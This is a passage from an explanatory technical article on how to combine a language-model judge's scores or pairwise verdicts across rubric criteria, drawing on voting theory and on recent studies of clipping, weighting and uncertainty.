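The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion a gain of 1, even though they used the correct labels, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have. On PointRubric, the share of prompts whose responses the model ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 79.1% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

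Rescaling also changes the random errors. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on both completeness and format, and the gain is 4 for completeness and 18 for format. Dividing by the gains reduces the standard deviations to 0.5 and 0.11. The two criteria added the same amount of noise to the total before rescaling, but completeness now adds more than four times as much as format.

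Unequal gains can also help if the better response meets the criteria with large gains. Mistral-7B ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

GDPO, a training method that *RankBuffer* (2026) includes as a baseline, also tries to give the criteria equal influence. It normalises each criterion's rewards separately before combining them. If it does this by dividing by the spread of the rewards, it may have a similar drawback. When the responses hardly differ on a criterion, the differences are mostly noise, and dividing by a small spread amplifies them.

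### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues propose a different remedy called dual-center clipping. For each prompt, the method sorts the judge's scores for all responses on all criteria, then divides them into a low group and a high group, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to their group's median. The two medians become the limits. The method moves any score outside them to the nearest limit, then averages the results.

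In the example, the sorted scores are −9, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 9. The best split separates the negative scores from the positive ones, with medians of −3 and 3. Clipping turns A's scores into 3, 2 and −3, and B's into −3, −2 and 3. A now wins with an average of 0.67 to B's −0.67, because format now counts only as much as accuracy.

The researchers tested the method on PointRubric and on RubricHub-6, a harder set with 16 criteria and six responses for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each method ranked all the responses correctly.

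| Method | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.3% | 84.9% | 14.9% | 37.0% |
| Yes or no only | 31.4% | 62.8% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6% | 85.1% | 13.5% | 36.1% |
| Clipped scores | 77.2% | 85.4% | 16.1% | 42.1% |

Clipping did best in all four tests, but the gains were mostly small. It ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly overall, compared with 961 for the raw scores. With Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, it beat the second-best method by a single group. On a separate set of PointRubric prompts, the same judge did slightly better with raw scores (81.6%) than with clipped ones (81.0%). Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting high scores, since a version without the lower limit ranked 1,004 groups correctly.

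The method had a larger effect when Fan and colleagues used the scores to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks. On WritingBench, a writing test marked from 10 to 100, the model scored 43.3 before training. After training, it averaged 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores, over three training runs.

The main ranking tests define the best response as the one that meets the most criteria, according to labels that came mostly from models. The results therefore show how well each method recovers the number of criteria met. They don't show whether people would prefer the winning response.

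Fan and colleagues also ran a test in which some criteria counted more than others. PointRubric gives hard requirements a weight of 3 and softer ones a weight of 1, and the correct ranking in this test used those weights. Yet using the same weights to combine the judge's scores improved the ranking in only four of ten settings and made it worse in four. A weight of 3 doesn't triple a criterion's influence relative to one with a weight of 1 if their gains differ.

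These scores are all pointwise, but comparisons can have the same problem. If a judge often gives verdicts of ±2 on format but never goes beyond ±1 on accuracy, format can have twice the influence of accuracy even when their weights are equal. A scale that ends at ±2 at least prevents the extreme scores that clipping is meant to remove.

### Keeping only the order

A more radical remedy is to ignore the sizes of the scores altogether. RLVR², a method for training models on rubrics, does this. As Fan and colleagues describe it, RLVR² records only a win, tie or loss for each pair of responses on each criterion. It then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for every criterion and averages the results. If $u_k(i)$ is the fitted score, or utility, of response $i$ on criterion $k$, its overall score is

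$$U(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k(i).$$

With only a few responses per prompt, one will often win all its comparisons on a criterion, so the fit needs the penalty on large scores described earlier.

With two responses, this is a simple majority vote. Each criterion has one comparison, so every win produces the same gap in utility, whether the judge was nearly certain or almost undecided. In the worked pair, B would win by two criteria to one.

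A third response can provide some information about the size of the gap between two others. Suppose A beats B on accuracy and B beats A on clarity, so they tie. If Response C ranks between them on accuracy and last on clarity, A is two places above B on accuracy, but B is only one place above A on clarity.

| Response | Utility for accuracy | Utility for clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $u$ | 0 | $u/2$ |
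| B | $-u$ | $u$ | 0 |
| C | 0 | $-u$ | $-u/2$ |

A now beats B because C ranks between them on accuracy but not on clarity. That is reasonable if C's position reflects a larger gap in accuracy than in clarity. But the result for A and B now depends on which other response is in the set. Many rules have this property, for reasons given in the next section. *MatrixReward* (2026) also records how often each response wins on each criterion, but it combines the win rates by their distance from an ideal profile (covered in a later section).

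In Fan and colleagues' tests, RLVR² beat raw scores in only one of the four settings, RubricHub-6 with Qwen3.6-27B (38.8% against 37.0%). It did much worse than raw scores with the weaker Mistral-7B on PointRubric (65.9% against 75.3%).

Using only the order of the scores can magnify small errors. Suppose two responses both meet a criterion and the judge scores them 20.3 and 19.8. That difference barely affects a sum of raw scores when the typical gain is about 22. But if RLVR² records it as a win, it counts as much as a win over a response that fails the criterion. Treating small gaps as ties would help, but it requires choosing a threshold.

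These results also don't show how RLVR² performs with direct comparisons. Fan and colleagues derived the wins and losses from the same pointwise scores they used for the other methods, so they never gave the judge two responses together. Their experiment is a fair test of the combining rule, but it doesn't measure whether direct comparison would improve the verdicts.

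## What must a rule for combining criteria give up?

Combining verdicts on several criteria is formally the same problem as counting votes. Each criterion corresponds to a voter and each response to a candidate, so if response A beats response B on clarity, that counts as one vote for A over B. Theorists have studied voting rules since the eighteenth century, and several of their results apply to rubrics.

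### Two responses

With only two responses, simple majority works well. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a win or a tie for every possible set of verdicts.
- It treats the criteria alike, so exchanging the verdicts on accuracy and clarity changes nothing.
- It treats the responses alike, so exchanging the labels A and B exchanges the result.
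- If A is level or ahead and one more verdict shifts in A's favour, A wins.

A team that prefers another rule for two responses, such as a weighted vote, has to reject at least one of these conditions, usually the equal treatment of criteria.

Majority rule is more complicated when several judges each assess several criteria. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* gives an example in which three advisers compare two applicants for a university chair.

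| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on each criterion | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, but B wins on two of the three criteria. A team with a panel of judges therefore has to decide in advance whether to combine judgements across judges or across criteria first.

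### Three responses and a cycle

Suppose a judge ranks three responses on three criteria.

| Place | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and clarity. Each response loses one comparison by two criteria to one, so there is no best response under majority rule. The cycle comes from the rule, because the judge's order on each criterion is consistent. This differs from the cycles described earlier, which were in a judge's overall preferences.

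A knockout doesn't solve the problem because, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, whoever sets the order of the comparisons can choose the winner. The response left out of the first comparison always wins. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C are compared first, B wins and then loses to A.

An anchor hides the cycle in a similar way. With C as the anchor, B beats C and A loses to C, so the ranking is B, C, A. With A as the anchor, the ranking is C, A, B, and with B it is A, B, C, so each response comes first under one anchor.

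Three responses can be ranked on three criteria in 216 possible combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If the rankings were random and unrelated, a cycle would therefore occur 5.6% of the time. Cycles should be rarer when good responses tend to be good in several ways, but they become more likely as the number of responses grows.

Requiring a larger majority can still produce cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who prefers an option only if it is better on at least 11 of 12 criteria. Suppose there are twelve responses, ordered from 1 to 12 on the first criterion, and each later criterion uses the previous order with its first response moved to the end. Response 1 then beats Response 2 on every criterion except the second. Similarly, each later response beats the next on 11 criteria, and Response 12 beats Response 1 on 11.

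### Arrow's theorem

Cycles might seem to be a peculiarity of majority rule that a better rule would avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule based only on rankings has some such defect. With three or more responses and at least two criteria, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever order the responses have on each criterion.
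- **One consistent ranking.** The result places all the responses in a single order, with ties allowed.
- **Unanimity.** If A is better than B on every criterion, A ranks above B.
- **Independence.** The order of A and B depends only on how they compare with each other on each criterion, not on any third response.
- **No dictator.** No single criterion overrules all the others every time.

Suppose a rule for three criteria meets the independence condition and treats all criteria and all responses alike. It must then treat every two-to-one split the same way. If the majority wins, the rankings in the table produce a cycle, and if the minority wins, they produce the reverse cycle. To avoid a cycle, the rule must treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

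Now consider the case where the rankings are A, B, C on accuracy; A, C, B on completeness; and B, A, C on clarity. The criteria split two to one between A and B, so A and B tie, and B and C tie for the same reason. In a consistent ranking, A and C would then have to tie too. But A is better than C on all three criteria, so unanimity requires A to win. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat criteria or responses unequally, which this example does not.

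Each of the common rules gives up at least one of these conditions.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Simple majority, pair by pair | One consistent ranking, because it can cycle |
| Weighted vote | One consistent ranking, or the ban on dictators if one criterion has more than half the weight |
| Priority order | The ban on dictators |
| Dominance | One consistent ranking, because it leaves some pairs unranked |
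| Points for each place in a ranking | Independence |
| Comparison with one anchor | Independence |

The previous section's weights (0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity) are a borderline case. With these weights and the rankings that produced the cycle, A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C.

A team can also give up the first condition if it knows that some rankings won't occur. Suppose three responses differ only in length, and each criterion has an ideal length, so that responses get worse the further they are from it. With an odd number of such criteria and no ties, majority rule never cycles. But a general-purpose rubric can't rely on such a simple pattern.

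The decision theorist Fishburn argues that consistency should not be treated as sacred, because reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. Even if he is right, a developer who has to send a user one response still needs a way to choose it.

### How a third response can reverse two others

The Borda count gives each response points for its place on each criterion. With three responses, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show how this rule breaks independence with an example of five people choosing between colours. The example also works with five criteria in place of the five people.

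Suppose response A is better than response B on accuracy, completeness and clarity, but worse on tone and format. With two responses, a win earns one point, so A leads 3–2. Suppose we then add response C, which is worse than B on every criterion but better than A on tone and format.

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
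| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

B now beats A, although no verdict between them has changed. As with RLVR² in the previous section, the new order is reasonable if C's position reflects a large gap between A and B. But C could just as well be a slightly worse copy of B, and a second copy would widen B's lead to 12–9. This is a practical risk when the responses come from one model and many are nearly identical.

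A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the verdicts has the same weakness. If every pair has the same number of verdicts, the model orders the responses by their total wins, which is also the Borda order.

Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, study rules that remove the weakest responses and then count again. They use a version of the Borda score that adds up a response's margins against all the others. If $m_{ij}$ is the number of criteria on which $i$ beats $j$ minus the number on which it loses, the score of response $i$ is

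$$\beta_i = \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}.$$

In the example, A scores 1 + 1 = 2, B scores −1 + 5 = 4, and C scores −1 − 5 = −6. Once C is removed, A beats B 3–2. If one response beats every other response on a majority of criteria, this kind of elimination always selects it.

But elimination can't restore full independence. In the three-way cycle, every response scores zero, so A and B tie, even though A beats B when C is absent.

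Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend choosing at random in such cases. If one response beats every other, their method, maximal lotteries, always chooses it. In the three-way cycle, it gives each response a one-third chance. This is reasonable for a system that may vary its output, but it doesn't give a developer a fixed ranking to report.

### Scores that are comparable across criteria

A weighted sum of scores avoids the problem. It ranks the responses consistently, puts one response above another when every criterion does, compares two responses without regard to a third, and doesn't require one criterion to decide every comparison. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), on welfare economics, calls Arrow's independence condition "an unfortunate idea" and regrets that economists neglected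 information about preferences that choices alone don't reveal.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that having scores doesn't remove the impossibility if the scores can't be compared across criteria. To compare them, we need to know how many points of clarity equal a two-point gap in accuracy.

For a weighted sum, scores on different criteria need to be comparable in the size of a point but not in their overall level, because adding the same amount to every response's score on one criterion doesn't change the winner. In the example from the first section, A scored 6 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, B scored 5 and 7, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gave B a win by 5.6 to 5.4. If the judge added two points to both clarity scores, B would still win by 0.2. If it instead halved them, to 2 and 3.5, A would win by 4.8 to 4.55.

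Escaping the theorem therefore requires calibration, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone has to check that a point on each criterion means the same thing from one response to the next. A team that has only win-or-loss verdicts can't recover calibrated scores by choosing a cleverer rule.

### Criteria are not people

The comparison with voting has limits, because fairness requires giving people equal votes but doesn't require giving criteria equal weight. A medical team may reasonably let accuracy overrule tone every time, in which case breaking Arrow's ban on dictators isn't a defect.

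Comparability is also easier to justify for criteria. It is hard to weigh one voter's satisfaction against another's, but one person can decide how much clarity to give up for an extra correct fact. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make a similar point about a panel of doctors choosing a treatment. The panel serves only one patient, so its decision should perhaps meet the standards we apply to an individual's choice.

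Treating criteria alike also has a less obvious drawback, which is that one mistake can change the winner when two would not. Nurmi shows this by applying a theorem by Baigent to two criteria that disagree about A and B. If the judge gets one of the verdicts wrong, the criteria agree, and the response they both favour has to win. If it gets both wrong, the criteria disagree again, and a rule that treats them alike must return the original result.

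### How people choose on three attributes

May also tested whether people fall into such cycles. He asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

These descriptions have the same pattern as the three responses above. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 17 students chose in a cycle. All 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as majority rule predicts.

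The number of cycles alone is weak evidence, since about 15 or 16 of the 62 students would be expected to produce one if they all chose by tossing coins. The direction of the cycles is much stronger evidence, because if both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 17 going the predicted way would be about 1 in 130,000.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that a single scale of value can't describe people's preferences in many economic situations. But most of the students, 45 in all, avoided a cycle, and 21 of those ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent, as a priority order would. The choices were also hypothetical, so they may not show how anyone would choose a partner.

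### When adding up differences gives a consistent order

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" contain more information than wins and losses, so they might seem to prevent cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, worked out when this is true. In his additive difference model, a person compares two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. For responses, let $u_k(A)$ be the quality of A on criterion $k$. The judge prefers A to B if

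$$\sum_k \phi_k\big(u_k(A) - u_k(B)\big) > 0.$$

The function $\phi_k$ converts a difference in quality into its contribution to the choice. It increases with the difference, and swapping the two responses reverses its sign.

Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, this model avoids cycles and similar inconsistencies for all possible options only if every $\phi_k$ is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its contribution. The model then gives the same result as a weighted sum of separate scores. With two criteria, the functions may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of units. With one criterion, the order is always consistent.

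A scale from −2 to 2 isn't linear, because a difference of 2 and a difference of 5 both become 2. Suppose an accurate judge would give these scores from 1 to 7:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

If the judge reports the differences on a scale that stops at ±2, the verdicts are:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Sum |
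|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| B against C | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| C against A | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each response beats the next in a cycle, always by the same margin, although A has the highest total score. A scale from −6 to 6 would remove this cycle only if the judge reported a difference of 4 as twice a difference of 2. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people's judgements of differences are typically non-linear.

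Tversky's proof assumes smooth functions rather than a few fixed grades, but the example shows that fixed grades can also produce inconsistencies. The theorem guarantees only that some possible set of options will produce an inconsistency, so it can't be used to predict how often inconsistencies will occur in a particular set of responses.

### The trouble with ignoring small differences

Ignoring tiny differences so that they don't decide a priority order can also create cycles. Suppose a rule compares two responses on accuracy first, and on clarity only if their accuracy scores are within 3 points.

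| Response | Accuracy out of 100 | Clarity out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 7 |
| B | 92 | 5 |
| C | 94 | 3 |

A beats B on clarity, and B beats C on clarity. But C is 4 points more accurate than A, so C beats A.

Tversky tested such a rule with gambles whose prizes ranged from $4.00 to $5.00, with larger prizes less likely to be won. As Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain, someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning are close, but the one with the better odds when they are far apart.

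Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose choices seemed to follow this pattern. Each then compared every pair of five gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. One student preferred each gamble to the next in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the first over the last in only 15%.

In another experiment, students selected college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again chose participants, 15 of the 36, whose earlier answers fitted the threshold rule. Cycles made up 30.7% of their triples, compared with 19.9% expected if their underlying preferences were consistent and 30.2% if they followed the rule. Because he selected the participants and designed the options to produce cycles, these experiments show that systematic cycles are possible but not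 that they are common.

Tversky still thought that comparing one attribute at a time could be sensible. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is easier than working out the combined value of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability, and that ease may justify an occasional cycle.

A developer who improves a response step by step could run into the same problem. Tversky describes a car buyer who adds one accessory after another to a $2,089 car because each seems worth its small cost. At $2,593, the buyer would rather have the original car. Similarly, each revision of a response might beat the previous one by adding a useful detail in a few extra words, until the final version is so long that it loses to the first.

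### Can a large gain offset a loss?

A rule is compensatory if a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. This property is separate from whether the rule can produce cycles.

| | A large gain can offset a loss | A later criterion can't offset a decisive loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Never cycles** | Weighted sum of comparable scores | Strict priority order |
| **Can cycle** | Weighted mean of verdicts on a limited scale | Priority order that ignores small differences |

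Compensation is reasonable when the qualities can replace each other. For example, a reader may accept a slightly less polished summary if it covers more of the article. Compensation is dangerous when one fault, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, makes the whole response useless.

A limited scale can allow too much compensation because it limits how much any loss counts. With equal weights, a response with a wrong dose might get −2 for accuracy and +1 each for clarity, tone and format, and so win by one point. Simple majority allows even more compensation, since any two small wins outweigh one loss, however serious. If no gain should make up for a wrong dose, the rule also needs a hard requirement for accuracy.

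### What a weight means

In a weighted sum of scores, the weights determine how much a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, one point of accuracy is worth about 2.3 points of clarity. A team can't choose sensible weights from the importance of each criterion alone, because the right weights also depend on the scales. If the judge scored clarity out of 70 instead of 7, multiplying every clarity score by ten, the team would have to divide clarity's weight by ten to keep the same trade-off.

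In a weighted vote, a criterion's weight is its voting strength, and changing it matters only if that changes which groups of criteria can win. Suppose accuracy and completeness each have a weight of 0.49 and clarity has 0.02. If there are no ties, any two criteria outvote the third, so clarity has as much influence as accuracy, just as it would if the weights were equal.

If the team raises the weight on accuracy to 0.51 and lowers the weight on completeness to 0.47, the accuracy vote decides every comparison that isn't tied on accuracy. In a weighted sum of scores, the same small change would usually make almost no difference. A team that switches from scores to votes therefore can't expect its old weights to have the same effect.

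### Counting one quality twice

When two criteria measure nearly the same quality, that quality gets extra weight. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on accuracy and trails by 1.5 on clarity. With equal weights, A wins by an average of 0.25. If we add a readability criterion and B leads by 1.5 there too, the average becomes (2 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3 = −0.33, and B wins. The new criterion raises the weight of clear writing from half to two-thirds, although nobody decided that it should matter more.

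Criteria also differ from voters in an election because two criteria with the same content may be only one reason, while two voters with the same opinions each deserve a vote. Suzuki and colleagues exclude exact duplicates by assuming that no two criteria hold for the same set of options, but near-duplicates that differ on even one option still satisfy this assumption.

A team can check for duplicate criteria with the same kind of edit that tests for a halo effect. Correcting a wrong date should improve accuracy without affecting clarity, but it is hard to think of an edit that would improve clarity without improving readability.

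Keeping both questions can still reduce noise if their errors aren't identical. The author can then split one weight between them, as in the earlier case of wording and layout. In the example, accuracy would keep a weight of 0.5, clarity and readability would get 0.25 each, and A would again win by 0.25.

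## Should the judge or a fixed rule do the combining?

A fixed rule is easier to check and change than a judge's own way of combining the criteria. Suppose a team compares customer-service replies on accuracy, completeness and friendliness, and notices that the winners are often cheerful but incomplete. If it has stored the verdict on each criterion, it can see how much friendliness contributed to each win, lower its weight and recalculate a month of results. If the judge combined the criteria itself, the team would have to rewrite the prompt and repeat every comparison, and it still wouldn't know how much friendliness counted. A fixed rule also always gives the same result from the same verdicts.

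A judge, on the other hand, can notice that one flaw makes a response's other merits irrelevant. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a medical question where this matters. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq to begin with, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

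Suppose Response A applies the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Response B recommends 150 mEq and shows no working.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | No |
| Shows the steps, then reduces the dose for safety | 3 | No | No |
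| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | No | No |
| Pitfall: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **7** | **5** |

The dangerous answer wins, which is an example of the compensation problem described in the previous section. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) raises the same objection to weighted sums of yes-or-no labels.

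A hard requirement doesn't easily solve the problem. The rubric labels both the formula and the safe dose "essential", so a rule that rejects any response missing an essential criterion would reject B as well as A. The rubric's author could make only the dose a hard requirement, but would have to foresee the problem. A judge with the rubric can see that an overdose is worse than missing arithmetic, even if nobody wrote that down.

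### Adding up the rubric or keeping it in view

Gunjal and colleagues tested the two approaches by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. In the explicit version, it decided whether a response met each criterion, and a program calculated the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one overall rating from 1 to 10.

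The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 health questions from HealthBench, which marks answers against criteria written by clinicians, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The table gives the models' scores out of 100. The model named beside each rubric method wrote the rubrics for that method.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
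| One rating, with a reference answer in view | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| One rating with the rubric in view, by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| One rating with the rubric in view, by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The implicit version did better in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. With o3-mini's rubrics, the weighted sum was hardly better on HealthBench than a rating with no rubric. The science results are less certain, because the scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points when the researchers repeated the test four times. Those repeats also measure only how much a trained model's answers vary, not how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again.

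Gunjal and colleagues attribute the result to the judge's ability to balance the criteria differently for each prompt, which fixed weights can't do. They add that the weighted sum is more transparent and easier to control. Scale AI, their employer, goes further in its plain-language summary, *Rubrics as Rewards*, and concludes that for complex tasks it is better to trust a capable judge than a simple formula.

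The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the two versions differ in more than how they combine the criteria. The explicit judge could only mark each criterion as met or unmet, while the implicit judge could give partial credit for a criterion that a response nearly met. The implicit judge also read all the criteria together.

The loss of partial credit is a more likely explanation than any benefit from reading them together, since yes-or-no labels also did badly in the tests of CriterAlign. Reading them together didn't help in a *MatrixReward* test where a judge compared responses on each criterion and an outside rule combined the verdicts. Models trained this way averaged 63.0 over four writing and chat benchmarks when the judge gave each verdict in a separate request, and 62.2 when it gave all of them in one.

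The implicit judge doesn't seem to have relied on the stated weights either. In a further experiment on HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues removed the weights from the rubric, and the trained model scored 37.6 instead of 37.2. The judge may have inferred each criterion's importance without the weights, or the weights may have made little difference to the ratings. Either way, a team that cares about its weights can't assume that a judge will apply them.

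This experiment used only pointwise judgements, so its result doesn't show whether the judge or a fixed rule should combine pairwise verdicts. Pairwise verdicts can give a fixed rule better information than yes-or-no labels can.

### Estimating the weights

A team can keep the combining rule outside the judge but use data or a model to set the rule's weights. *MAPLE* (Jinji, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairwise verdicts. Several language models compare the responses on each criterion, and MAPLE combines their verdicts using estimates of each criterion's importance and each judge's reliability. Jinji and colleagues report that MAPLE agrees with people more closely than the methods they compared it with.

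*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also compares criteria in pairs. For each prompt, a model decides which of two criteria matters more, once in each display order. If it gives the same answer both times, the preferred criterion should have $\alpha$ times the weight of the other. Otherwise the two should have equal weight. The researchers put these ratios in a matrix and use a method Thomas Saaty published in 1977 to calculate the weights that fit them best. *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already applied Saaty's approach, the analytic hierarchy process, to language-model judges.

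Yang and colleagues give an example in which two answers respond to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights on correctness, heading and closing, the wrong answer wins by two criteria to one. If the model judges correctness more important than each of the other two criteria, and those two equally important, then $\alpha = 3$ gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

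With $\alpha = 2$, the two answers would tie. In general, if one essential criterion outranks $n$ minor ones of equal importance, its weight is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}.$$

It outweighs all the minor criteria together only if $\alpha$ is greater than $n$. Better weights therefore make compensation less likely but don't rule it out, because choosing the weights is separate from choosing how to combine the scores, as Fan and colleagues note.

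The model's comparisons of criteria can also run in a circle. Yang and colleagues detect this with Saaty's consistency index,

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1},$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which equals $K$ when all the ratios agree. For three criteria and $\alpha = 3$, a clear order of importance gives an index of 0.07, and a cycle gives 0.67. The clear order doesn't give exactly zero because the method uses the same ratio for every difference, although the first criterion should outweigh the third by more than it outweighs the second. When the index is too high for the number of criteria, the model sees its earlier answers and reasons and compares all the pairs again. A cycle that survives gives the three criteria equal weights.

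### What better weights add

Yang and colleagues tested several sets of weights on six collections of labelled pairs. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no labels, so only the weights differed. The table shows how much each method gained over equal weights, which were right on 73.0% of pairs on average.

| How the method sets the weights | Average gain | Range over the six collections |
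|---|---|---|
| A model assigns numbers to all criteria at once | 0.2 points | −0.9 to 0.8 |
| MAPLE's estimates of importance | 1.0 points | −0.2 to 1.8 |
| Importance labels, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 2.6 |
| Lower weights for overlapping criteria | 1.7 points | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Paired comparisons of criteria | 2.6 points | 1.3 to 4.2 |

The MAPLE result covers only its way of weighting criteria, applied to pointwise labels. The full system also uses pairwise verdicts and estimates each judge's reliability, so its gain over equal weights could be larger.

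Comparing criteria separately seems important. When the model compared all pairs of criteria in a single request for each display order, the average gain fell from 2.6 to 0.9 points. Reducing the weight of overlapping criteria did slightly better than importance labels, which suggests that double counting causes much of the problem with equal weights.

The figure of 2.6 points may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each collection. But the method still beat its strongest competitor on average over four collections with every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upwards. It also needs many requests. A rubric with ten criteria takes 90, or 180 if the model has to repeat them. The team makes these requests once per prompt, however many responses it evaluates.

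Some of the gain from unequal weights may come from breaking ties, as it did when averages replaced GPT-4o's most likely scores. Suppose 20% of pairs tie under equal weights and each tie counts as half correct. If new weights pick the right winner in 60% of those pairs, accuracy rises by 2 points even if no other result changes.

### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

A criterion can be important even if the judge can't assess it reliably. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each judgement by how certain it is. The judge answers the same yes-or-no question in six wordings, and the majority answer becomes the label. If the answers differ, the judgement is uncertain.

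The researchers convert this disagreement into a weight by conformal calibration, which compares a new judgement with about 2,000 earlier ones whose correct labels they know. For each earlier judgement, the error is the share of wordings that gave the wrong answer. For the new judgement, they take the share of wordings that disagree with the majority answer, and its weight is approximately the share of earlier judgements whose error was at least that large.

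A unanimous answer always gets a weight of 1. If at least one wording was wrong in 20% of the earlier judgements and at least two were wrong in 12%, a five-to-one majority gets a weight of 0.20 and a four-to-two majority gets 0.12.

Suppose two responses both clearly meet two criteria. On a third, the judge passes Response A under five of six wordings and fails Response B under five of six. With equal weights, A scores 1 and B scores 0.67. With the new weights, A still scores 1, but B scores $2/2.2 = 0.91$, so the uncertain criterion has much less influence. Because the weights can differ between two responses to the same prompt, adding up the differences on each criterion is no longer equivalent to subtracting one total from the other.

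Pan and colleagues tested three judges on five collections of labelled pairs. The full method beat a single wording with equal weights in all 15 tests, by 1.5 to 13.4 points and by 4.7 on average. Replacing the single answer with a majority vote, while keeping equal weights, accounted for 1.2 points of the average gain. The other 3.5 points came from the weights, because the full method used the same majority labels as the equal-weight vote.

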